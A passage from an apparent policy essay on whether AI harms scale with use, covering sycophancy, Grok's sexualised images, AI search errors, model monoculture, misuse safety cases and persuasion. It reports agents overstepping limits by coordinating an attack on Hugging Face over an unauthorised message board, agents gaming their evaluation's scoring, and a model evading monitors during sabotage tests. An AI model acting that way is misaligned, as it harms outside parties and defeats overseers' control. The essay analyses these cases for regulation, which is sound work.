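Existing trials are therefore compatible with both thousands of deaths a year and none, so they cannot settle whether everyday harm needs binding rules. A regulator also could not verify that a company had kept deaths below a limit, but it could require companies with enough users to conduct studies that no one else can.

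### Whether OpenAI's criteria would cover this harm

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting harm is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Harm to users' mental health is plausible, since there is an identifiable path from a model that endorses a delusion or a suicidal plan to a user who acts on it. Whether it is severe depends on the number of deaths, which is unknown, but 2,000 a year would be enough.

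This harm fails the measurability criterion as OpenAI words it, because the criterion asks for capability tests that closely track the harm. GPT-4o became more sycophantic because its tendencies changed, and a capability test could have given the same score before and after. OpenAI can measure the tendency, and now has about 1,000 or more difficult test conversations for each of the three kinds of trouble. But nobody has shown how these scores relate to deaths or injuries.

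Whether the harm is net new is debatable. People could already find encouragement for suicide or support for a delusion online in 2021, which counts against calling it new. However, the criterion also covers whether the same outcome was possible at the same scale and cost. Nothing in 2021 gave a billion people a confidant that was available at any hour and remembered earlier conversations. If those features caused the extra deaths, the deaths could qualify as net new.

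The harm also fails the last criterion because, as with the medical advice in the earlier example, OpenAI could correct the model after the first deaths. It withdrew the April 2025 update within days, but that remedy depends on somebody noticing the problem. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy because it was visible in the model's replies and in users' reactions. An increase of 1.7 deaths per million would not be visible in either, so the harm could continue for years even though it is easy to remedy in principle.

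OpenAI handles these risks through its ordinary release process instead. After withdrawing the update, it committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is indirect or an expert's impression. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. These commitments constrain OpenAI, but neither announcement specifies a rate of bad replies that would stop a release, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have to act on a rise in replies encouraging emotional reliance like the one it found in its replay study.

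## Harm to third parties and errors shared by many users

A chatbot can harm people who never use it, and some harms appear only when many people rely on the same model. Such harm can grow with use in three ways. If each use carries a separate risk, twice the use causes about twice the harm. Harms can also be correlated, because one flaw in a shared model can affect many places at once. Other effects depend on market share and appear only after most people use similar systems, even if no single output is faulty.

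### Sexualised images from Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. In late 2025, anyone could reply to another person's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes how users flooded Grok with requests to undress women and children in photos. Each image harmed the person in it regardless of how many others existed, so the total harm grew with the number of images.

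Several groups counted the images independently. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images for the research group AI Forensics and used Google's Gemini model to label them. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted every suggestive image over 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Conger and her colleagues at the New York Times used one model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 to all 4.6 million images from the period.

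| Count | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 53% of images showed people in minimal attire |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | At least 41%, or 1.8 million images of women |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 65%, or about 3 million images of men, women and children |

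The last two results average about 8,300 and 11,400 images an hour over their periods, so the three hourly figures agree to within a factor of two. Some of the difference comes from the definitions, since CCDH included men and counted swimwear as revealing clothing.

Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Other evidence suggests that many had not. In a sample of about 500 posts reported by The Guardian, nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of users who called on Grok in a reply were replying to somebody else's post, although that figure includes requests unrelated to images.

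The number of images of children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Bouchaud checked the youngest-looking people by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, which would imply about 7,000 images over CCDH's period. The two samples cover different days, and judging age from a picture is hard, but both estimates are in the thousands.

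Demand was far less predictable than the type of image. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days. A forecast based on the earlier period would have been too low by a factor of 14, an error too large to meet even the factor-of-ten standard for a limit on estimated harm.

X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January. The following week it said nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. According to SpaceDaily, X also promised to block such images for all Grok users wherever they are illegal, while xAI answered questions about CCDH's findings with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen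 below 10% by 13–14 January, but that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images.

Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January and in October was still deciding whether X had broken the law. It could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app because of gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots. The company, now called SpaceXAI, nevertheless added restrictions to the app after Ofcom contacted it.

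A capability threshold would not have flagged this case, because software for undressing people in photos already existed. CCDH's chief executive argued that Grok was new in its distribution, ease of use and integration into a large platform. The harm also would not have counted as severe under criteria like OpenAI's, which define severe harm as deaths, grave injuries and economic damage.

X already had enough users to be in the top tier of the EU's Digital Services Act, so it had to assess the risks of its service and of important new features. Those duties did not prevent the flood of images, and a lower user threshold would have made no difference because X was already above it. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that the Act's rules on systemic risk should have helped to prevent the flood, and asks whether Europe needs more regulation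 of AI or better enforcement of the rules it has.

An ordinary content rule suits this harm best, because it applies from the first image and needs no estimate of exposure. The EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in December 2026. In September, Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Sexual images of children were illegal in many countries long before Grok, but those laws did not require anyone to test for them before release. Rules based on reach can require large services to test, which would help a content rule work before the harm occurs.

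### Wrong answers in web search

Errors in AI search answers also add up, though each is usually much less harmful than a sexualised image. Google places short summaries written by a Gemini model, called AI Overviews, above its search results. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the start-up Oumi tested Google with 4,326 questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a stronger model.

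Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year. TechSpot's figure of more than 57 million wrong answers an hour assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that one Overview in ten is wrong. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) gives 225 billion wrong answers a year, which matches a 9% error rate if half of all searches produce an Overview. But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found Overviews on only 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches.

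| Share of searches with an Overview | Wrong answers a year at a 9% error rate | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 450 billion | 51 million |
| 50% | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 62 billion | 7 million |

The lowest figure may be too low or too high. Half of Xu and colleagues' searches concerned sport, and Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions but only 9.5% of the others. People who ask Google a question are therefore exposed to Overviews at a much higher rate than the average.

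The error rate is also in dispute. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi used a model to check the answers, and that model can also err. The Decoder adds that the test did not show whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary results. If those results would have misled just as many people, the Overviews do not increase the number of people misled.

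Xu and colleagues instead measured whether the pages that an Overview cites support its claims. They split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. A claim without support may still be true, and some of these claims may have come from social media pages that the researchers could not read. The choice of unit affects the failure rate even more, since 11% of claims lacked support but 58% of Overviews contained at least one such claim.

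For health, the results depend heavily on the questions. Xu and colleagues found support for about 95% of health claims, but they had only 74 health Overviews. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 longer health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 57% of the cited statements. They also had GPT-4.1 grade the answers against physicians' criteria. For 2,065 answers, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those answers (about 13% of all graded Overviews) made at least one such claim. Yet 93.4% of the Overviews graded on a general criterion passed as free of factual errors, so a tester who does not know which mistake to look for may miss it.

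A capability threshold suits these errors poorly, because it puts stricter rules on more capable models, and the error rate fell as the model became more capable. A rule against illegal content would not help much either, since a wrong date for a museum's opening is not illegal. A rule based on reach fits better, because the number of people who saw the model's answers depended on where Google put them. Google Search is already in the top tier of the Digital Services Act, but its duties there include no maximum error rate. None of these studies measured what readers did with a wrong answer.

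### One flaw in many places

Errors like these can share a cause. The Star describes how Thomas Germain, a podcast host, published a blog post that falsely ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. A day later, Google also ranked him first when he searched for the subject. His post had changed an answer that anyone asking the same question might see.

In safety engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several components that are supposed to back each other up. If two pumps each fail on one demand in 100, and they fail independently, both fail on one demand in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, both fail on about one demand in 1,000. Engineers call that tenth the beta factor. Adding a third pump on the same fuel hardly helps, so designers use a different type of pump or a separate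 fuel supply.

Copies of one model have identical weights, so for an error in the weights the beta factor (the share of failures that come from a common cause) is close to one. An update can also introduce a flaw everywhere within days, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did.

Correlation between errors can change who suffers from them, even if the total number of errors stays the same. Suppose a million creditworthy people each apply to five lenders, and every lender wrongly rejects 5% of them. The lenders make 250,000 wrongful rejections in all. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.05⁵, and probably nobody is shut out. If all five use one model that always gives the same answer, 50,000 people cannot get a loan from any of them. An estimate of expected harm that only counts rejections would be the same in both cases.

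According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) found that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. For example, if two firms hire from the same pool using one ranking, the second firm to choose takes the next name on the list. If it makes its own assessment instead, it may notice someone whom the shared ranking misjudged.

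Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested whether shared components make the same people lose out repeatedly. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably had this effect. Results were mixed for sharing a foundation model, which is a general model that companies adapt to their own tasks. A common model can also have benefits. In work by Peng and Garg (2024), cited in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, a common model helped applicants identify viable matches but made outcomes more variable for those at high risk.

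Newer studies measure how far models' errors coincide. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the errors of a shared model as perfectly correlated, but language models give partly random answers, so the real figure is lower. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had copies of the same model answer 50 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation, ρ, of 0.68. It ranged from 0.59 for a Llama model to 0.83 for a Mistral model. The number of independent forecasters to which N copies are equivalent is

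N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Ten copies of an agent with a correlation of 0.68 give about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

Using a different developer's model may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

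*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that such estimates can "virtually disappear" depending on the analyst's choice of models, questions and baseline. Part of the reason is that some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose two forecasters who share no flaw each get 5% of easy questions and 65% of hard questions wrong. If half the questions are hard, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.4. Knowing why the errors match doesn't help someone who receives the same wrong answer twice, but it would help a regulator, because replacing one of the models would not help if the error comes from the difficulty of the question.

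The relevant measure of this kind of harm is the share of decisions in one market that depend on the same model. Capability thresholds miss it because testing a model doesn't reveal how many decisions depend on it. Counting users misses it too, since five lenders are only five business customers, even if they dominate a national market. A content rule may not prohibit any of the rejections, because each may be lawful by itself unless the errors fall mainly on a group that discrimination law protects. If a large share of lending decisions depends on one model, a regulator could require lenders to use different models or to give rejected applicants an independent review. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that equally accurate models often disagree about individuals, so using different models need not make decisions less accurate on average.

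### When most people use similar systems

Widespread chatbot use can mislead third parties even when the chatbots make no errors. Suppose a town council receives 1,000 letters about a new road. If ten of the writers used a chatbot, the council still hears a wide range of arguments. If 900 did and the chatbots suggested the same three points, the council may conclude that the town agrees far more than it does, even though every letter is accurate and its sender approved it.

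In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real requests with no single right answer. They found that individual models repeated themselves and that models from different developers gave similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared it to a river or a weaver. These results are good evidence about what models produce from the same prompt, but weaker evidence about culture, because people add their own details, edit the answers and read other things.

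A trial that randomly gives some individuals access to a chatbot would miss much of the effect, because people without access would still read letters their neighbours wrote with chatbots and apply to employers who use the same models. Researchers would have to compare whole towns or schools, or follow a society as use spreads, and then rule out other changes in the same period as causes.

Claims about a gradual loss of human influence go much further and rest mainly on argument. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. One is decisive, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The other is accumulative: smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, insecure systems and economic instability, weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse. On this account, harms that companies treat as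 minor could contribute to severe harm, but nobody has measured how they would combine or how close any society is to becoming that fragile.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power even if no model tries to seize it. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI systems take over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people. Competition discourages any one company or country from holding back, and losses in one area can speed up losses in another. For example, a state that depends less on income tax may listen less to its voters.

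One objection is that earlier machines also replaced a great deal of labour without ending human control. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that those machines still left institutions dependent on people for other work and that AI might not, but this reply is a forecast about how completely AI will replace people. Voters could also use their remaining influence to protect their position if they notice the decline early enough. The mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe is plausible, but they do not establish how probable it is.

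Capability thresholds are a poor defence against such effects because the danger depends on how widely institutions adopt AI. A model that falls below every threshold could still write most of a country's letters or screen most of its job applicants. Content rules do not apply to harmless metaphors or lawful business decisions. A threshold based on the number of users could make the largest services investigate their effects on society, but it would miss the combined effect of many smaller services. Detecting that would require measuring use across a whole sector, and it is unclear which company would have to act on the result.

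## Whether the risk of severe harm also grows with use

Capability thresholds mostly concern direct routes to severe harm, such as a biological attack by a malicious user or a break-in by an agent, rather than a gradual loss of influence. The remaining question is whether those risks also rise with the number of users, conversations or running copies.

### The misuse calculation

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a developer could estimate the risk from malicious users of a model that is already above a threshold. Their example concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An effort counts as an attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. Apart from the safeguards, the calculation has four main inputs:

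- a, the number of attempts in a year;
- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt;
- f(t), the distribution of the time t that people put into an attempt;
- p(t), the chance of success after time t, which a capable model raises.

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. A developer works out the risk with and without the model, and the difference is the harm the model adds.

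Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards in this formula as a delay rather than as the share of attempts they block. A novice has to spend time getting around refusals, filters and account bans before getting an answer, and some novices will give up. To measure the delay, the developer pays skilled testers to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards and adds time for each ban.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 novices a year attempt an attack. Those who finish the necessary work have a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people.

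| | Work needed | Share of novices who would persist that long | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 36 months | 2% | 10 |
| Model without safeguards | 3 months | 40% | 200 |
| Model with safeguards | 12 months | 10% | 50 |

The model with safeguards adds 40 expected deaths a year, compared with 190 for the same model without them.

Neither the damage from a successful attack nor the amount of work the model saves an attacker depends on how many people use the model. The number of attempts might depend on it, but less than it seems. Clymer and colleagues assume the same fixed number of attempts a year whether or not the model exists. On that assumption, the risk depends on the share of would-be attackers who can get access. If anyone can open an account, that share is close to 100% whether the service has ten million users or a billion, because a determined attacker will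 sign up for an obscure service if it is the one that helps.

In the earlier example of one would-be attacker per million users, attackers increased in proportion to users. That would be right if people who had never planned an attack began one because a capable model was already on their phone. The truth probably lies between a proportional increase and no increase, so a hundredfold growth in users could multiply the number of attempts by anything from one to a hundred.

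Growth can also weaken the safeguards. After release, many more people look for ways around them, including people who mean no harm but share what they find. If somebody published a method that removed the whole delay in the example, the added deaths would rise from 40 to 190, the same effect as an almost fivefold rise in the number of attempts. But a larger service gives its developer more failed attacks to learn from, so the net effect of growth on the delay is uncertain.

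Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer keep testing after release, and repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to pass the limit after a general method of bypassing the safeguards appears, because attacks take time to prepare. The argument is much weaker for harm that takes only a few requests. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

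Even so, the formula is a good reason to assess a model's abilities first. If a model does not improve anyone's chance of success, it adds no risk from misuse, however many people attempt an attack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, follows the same order. A developer first argues that a model lacks the dangerous ability, and needs to rely on safeguards only if the model has it.

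A model just below a threshold may still help an attacker a little. Suppose a weaker model shortened the work from 36 months to 30 and raised the share of novices who persist from 2% to 2.5%. With no safeguards and access for everyone, it would add 2.5 deaths a year. More users would add few more deaths, since every would-be attacker could already use the model. For deliberate misuse, it is therefore fair to set the tier by capability alone, provided the developer then judges the safeguards by how many potential attackers they have to stop.

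### Stolen and published weights

Nearly all the safeguards in this example run on the developer's servers. Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads published ones, can run the model without input filters, account bans or daily repairs, and may be able to train away its refusals. The delay drops almost to zero and stays there. The developer can no longer count the attempts. It also can't cut off access, which was the last resort in Clymer and colleagues' plan.

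After a model is stolen, the number of attempts to cause harm with it depends on who has a copy and how much computing power they have. A government that steals a model and keeps it secret may use it for only a few operations. If a thief posts the weights online, any would-be attacker can get them. Neither outcome depends on how many customers the developer has, although a popular service may run in more data centres, which gives thieves more places to attack.

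Capability is the right trigger for protecting weights, and the protection has to start before anyone outside the developer uses the model. OpenAI's precautions for Astra reflected this. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI began encrypting the weights and isolating test environments during development, before it had decided whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

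### Limiting access to Astra's strongest functions

While a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can reduce exposure by choosing who may use it. OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra at first, though it chose to offer the model widely despite the Critical rating. On 3 September 2026 it released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems, and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and API developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI says the rating means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

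The public version of Astra reviews code and repairs flaws but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a demonstration attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced functions at first. OpenAI planned to widen access to them later through Daybreak. Capability alone put Astra in the top tier, but OpenAI met the tier's requirements partly by limiting how many people could use its most dangerous functions.

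The invented example shows why this can work. If only one would-be attacker in ten could use the model without safeguards, the model would add 19 deaths a year, fewer than the 40 it adds with safeguards and open access. Vetting should let through fewer than one attacker in ten, because it aims to exclude them. Vetting does not remove the risk from a dishonest employee at a vetted company or from a stolen account.

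The separation also depends on the public version continuing to refuse restricted cyber requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around these restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attacks may succeed less often than the remaining 8.5% suggests, because filters and account checks add further protection, or more often, because attackers can try again. Limiting access to the strongest functions therefore complements the safeguards on the public version but cannot replace them.

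Small groups also tend to grow. On the day Astra's release began, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and other support for defenders of essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), Daybreak had thousands of participants by November, and OpenAI was giving a limited number of them GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI says this model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks.

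There are good reasons to widen access. The Vanguard USA reports complaints from security researchers that limits on defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistakenly flag legitimate work. A developer must weigh the extra defence against the extra chance of misuse. That chance depends more on how well the developer vets people than on how many get access.

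A small number of customers can still use a model heavily. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, which would equal 300 million chats of 1,000 tokens each. Counting accounts suits misuse risk, since each account may belong to an attacker or to someone an attacker could target. But it would miss most of this usage, which matters for harm that a model causes on its own initiative.

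### Running copies without outside users

In July 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in separate test environments, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. None of the 1,200 was working for a customer. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board nobody had authorised.

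In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents developed a general way to cheat on their evaluation within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model other than Astra, and that OpenAI took days to discover the break-in. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so neither model the agents ran on had that rating.

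More copies can increase the risk in two ways. First, they have more chances to find a way out. If each copy independently had a 0.1% chance, ten copies would have about a 1% chance of at least one success, and 1,200 would have about a 70% chance. Second, copies can share what they find, so all of them could use one copy's discovery within minutes. Limiting communication between copies could therefore matter as much as limiting their number.

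But the copies may not be independent. If the same training leads every copy to attempt the same forbidden shortcut, ten agents are nearly as likely to cause an incident as 1,200, although the larger group could do more damage before anyone stopped it. Determining how much the number of agents mattered in the July incident would require a comparison with smaller groups on the same tasks.

Failure rates in tests may not reflect the risk in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%) with safeguards switched off. OpenAI built a test around the hardest tasks from the evaluation in the July incident and deliberately included opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol took these opportunities in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

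If a service ran a million agent sessions a day, multiplying by 8.2% would give 82,000 unsanctioned actions a day. That figure would be meaningless, because the testers chose situations that made such actions likely and removed the protections that customers' agents have. OpenAI likewise warns that its figures do not describe normal use. A proper estimate needs at least two more factors. Suppose one ordinary session in 10,000 presents a comparable temptation and the safeguards miss one unsanctioned action in 100. Then

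1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.082 × 0.01 = 0.082 a day

or about 30 a year. If each of the two invented factors could be ten times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3,000 a year. Even a correct count would not be an estimate of severe harm, since most unsanctioned actions are probably minor.

The share of agents that joined the July attack, about 58%, is an even worse multiplier. The agents read each other's messages, so their 1,200 decisions were not independent. For predicting how often such an attack will occur, the incident is closer to a single observation.

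OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. But a lower rate does not guarantee fewer incidents. If Astra did twice as many tasks as its predecessor, the number of flags would be about the same.

OpenAI also monitors all external use of Astra in which the model can operate tools. In IEC 61508 terms, each harmful action the model attempts is a demand on the monitor, and more hours of agent work bring more demands. The monitor's failures may not be independent of those demands, since Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage.

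Capability is still a fair trigger for basic containment, because one sufficiently able agent could cause severe harm, but capability alone is not enough to decide how strict the containment should be. A developer that runs a thousand copies of a model with access to tools faces a different risk from one that runs a single copy, even if neither has customers. Developers can count running copies and agent hours much more easily than they can estimate what a billion people ask about, so a rule could require stronger isolation and monitoring as those counts rise. OpenAI already accepts that the risk of unauthorised actions applies during internal development as well as after release.

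### Persuasion and the size of the audience

For mass persuasion, the total effect is roughly the number of people reached times the average change per person. Recent models have become much better at changing the minds of the people they reach. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

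| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds. Its checkable claims then fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, which suggests it had won mainly by supplying more information.

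In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

These effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

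The experiments paid people to take part, whereas a political campaign has to find its own audience. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to measure the step of finding an audience too. They first ran two experiments with 10,417 people and found that chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates. In the first experiment, both increased support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower college fees. The increase was about 13 percentage points immediately afterward and about 5 points after five weeks. The finding that chatbots only match humans is now out of date, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven newer models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

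The difficulty of finding an audience may have changed less. When Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot conversation on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for taking part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, with a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, 57,000 votes. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise the 57,000 votes to 114,000, while getting half of the people who saw the advertisement to talk would raise them to more than 3 million.

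Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for conventional advertising. The comparison depends heavily on their assumption that the chatbot would keep its full experimental effect in the real world while an advertisement would keep only 1%, the lowest answer from the 12 experts they surveyed. With the median answer of 14%, conventional advertising would cost about $7 per voter. Their results are therefore better evidence that recruitment limits chatbot persuasion than that chatbots are already cheaper.

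The two studies are compatible, because one mainly measures the effect of a conversation and the other also addresses how many conversations will happen. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure tends to vary much more than persuasiveness, so it can matter more for mass persuasion.

A chatbot that people already use doesn't have to recruit an audience. Its total effect grows with the number of users even if it becomes no more persuasive, as in the earlier example of a model that shifts one voter in a hundred. Capability alone is therefore not a fair trigger for a risk tier when the harm is mass persuasion.

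The number of users would not always be the right measure either. One customer could use a model to write posts for thousands of social media accounts and reach millions of people who have never used a chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that flooding social media might be more cost-effective than the conversations they studied. A rule would therefore need to consider both how many people talk to the model and how widely customers distribute its messages, although developers can directly observe only the first.

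How often people talk to a chatbot may also matter. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound a persuasive effect that otherwise mostly fades within months. If repeated conversations do, a chatbot that people consult every day could influence them far more than a campaign that reaches the same number of people once, and a threshold for persuasion would have to count conversations per person as well as people.
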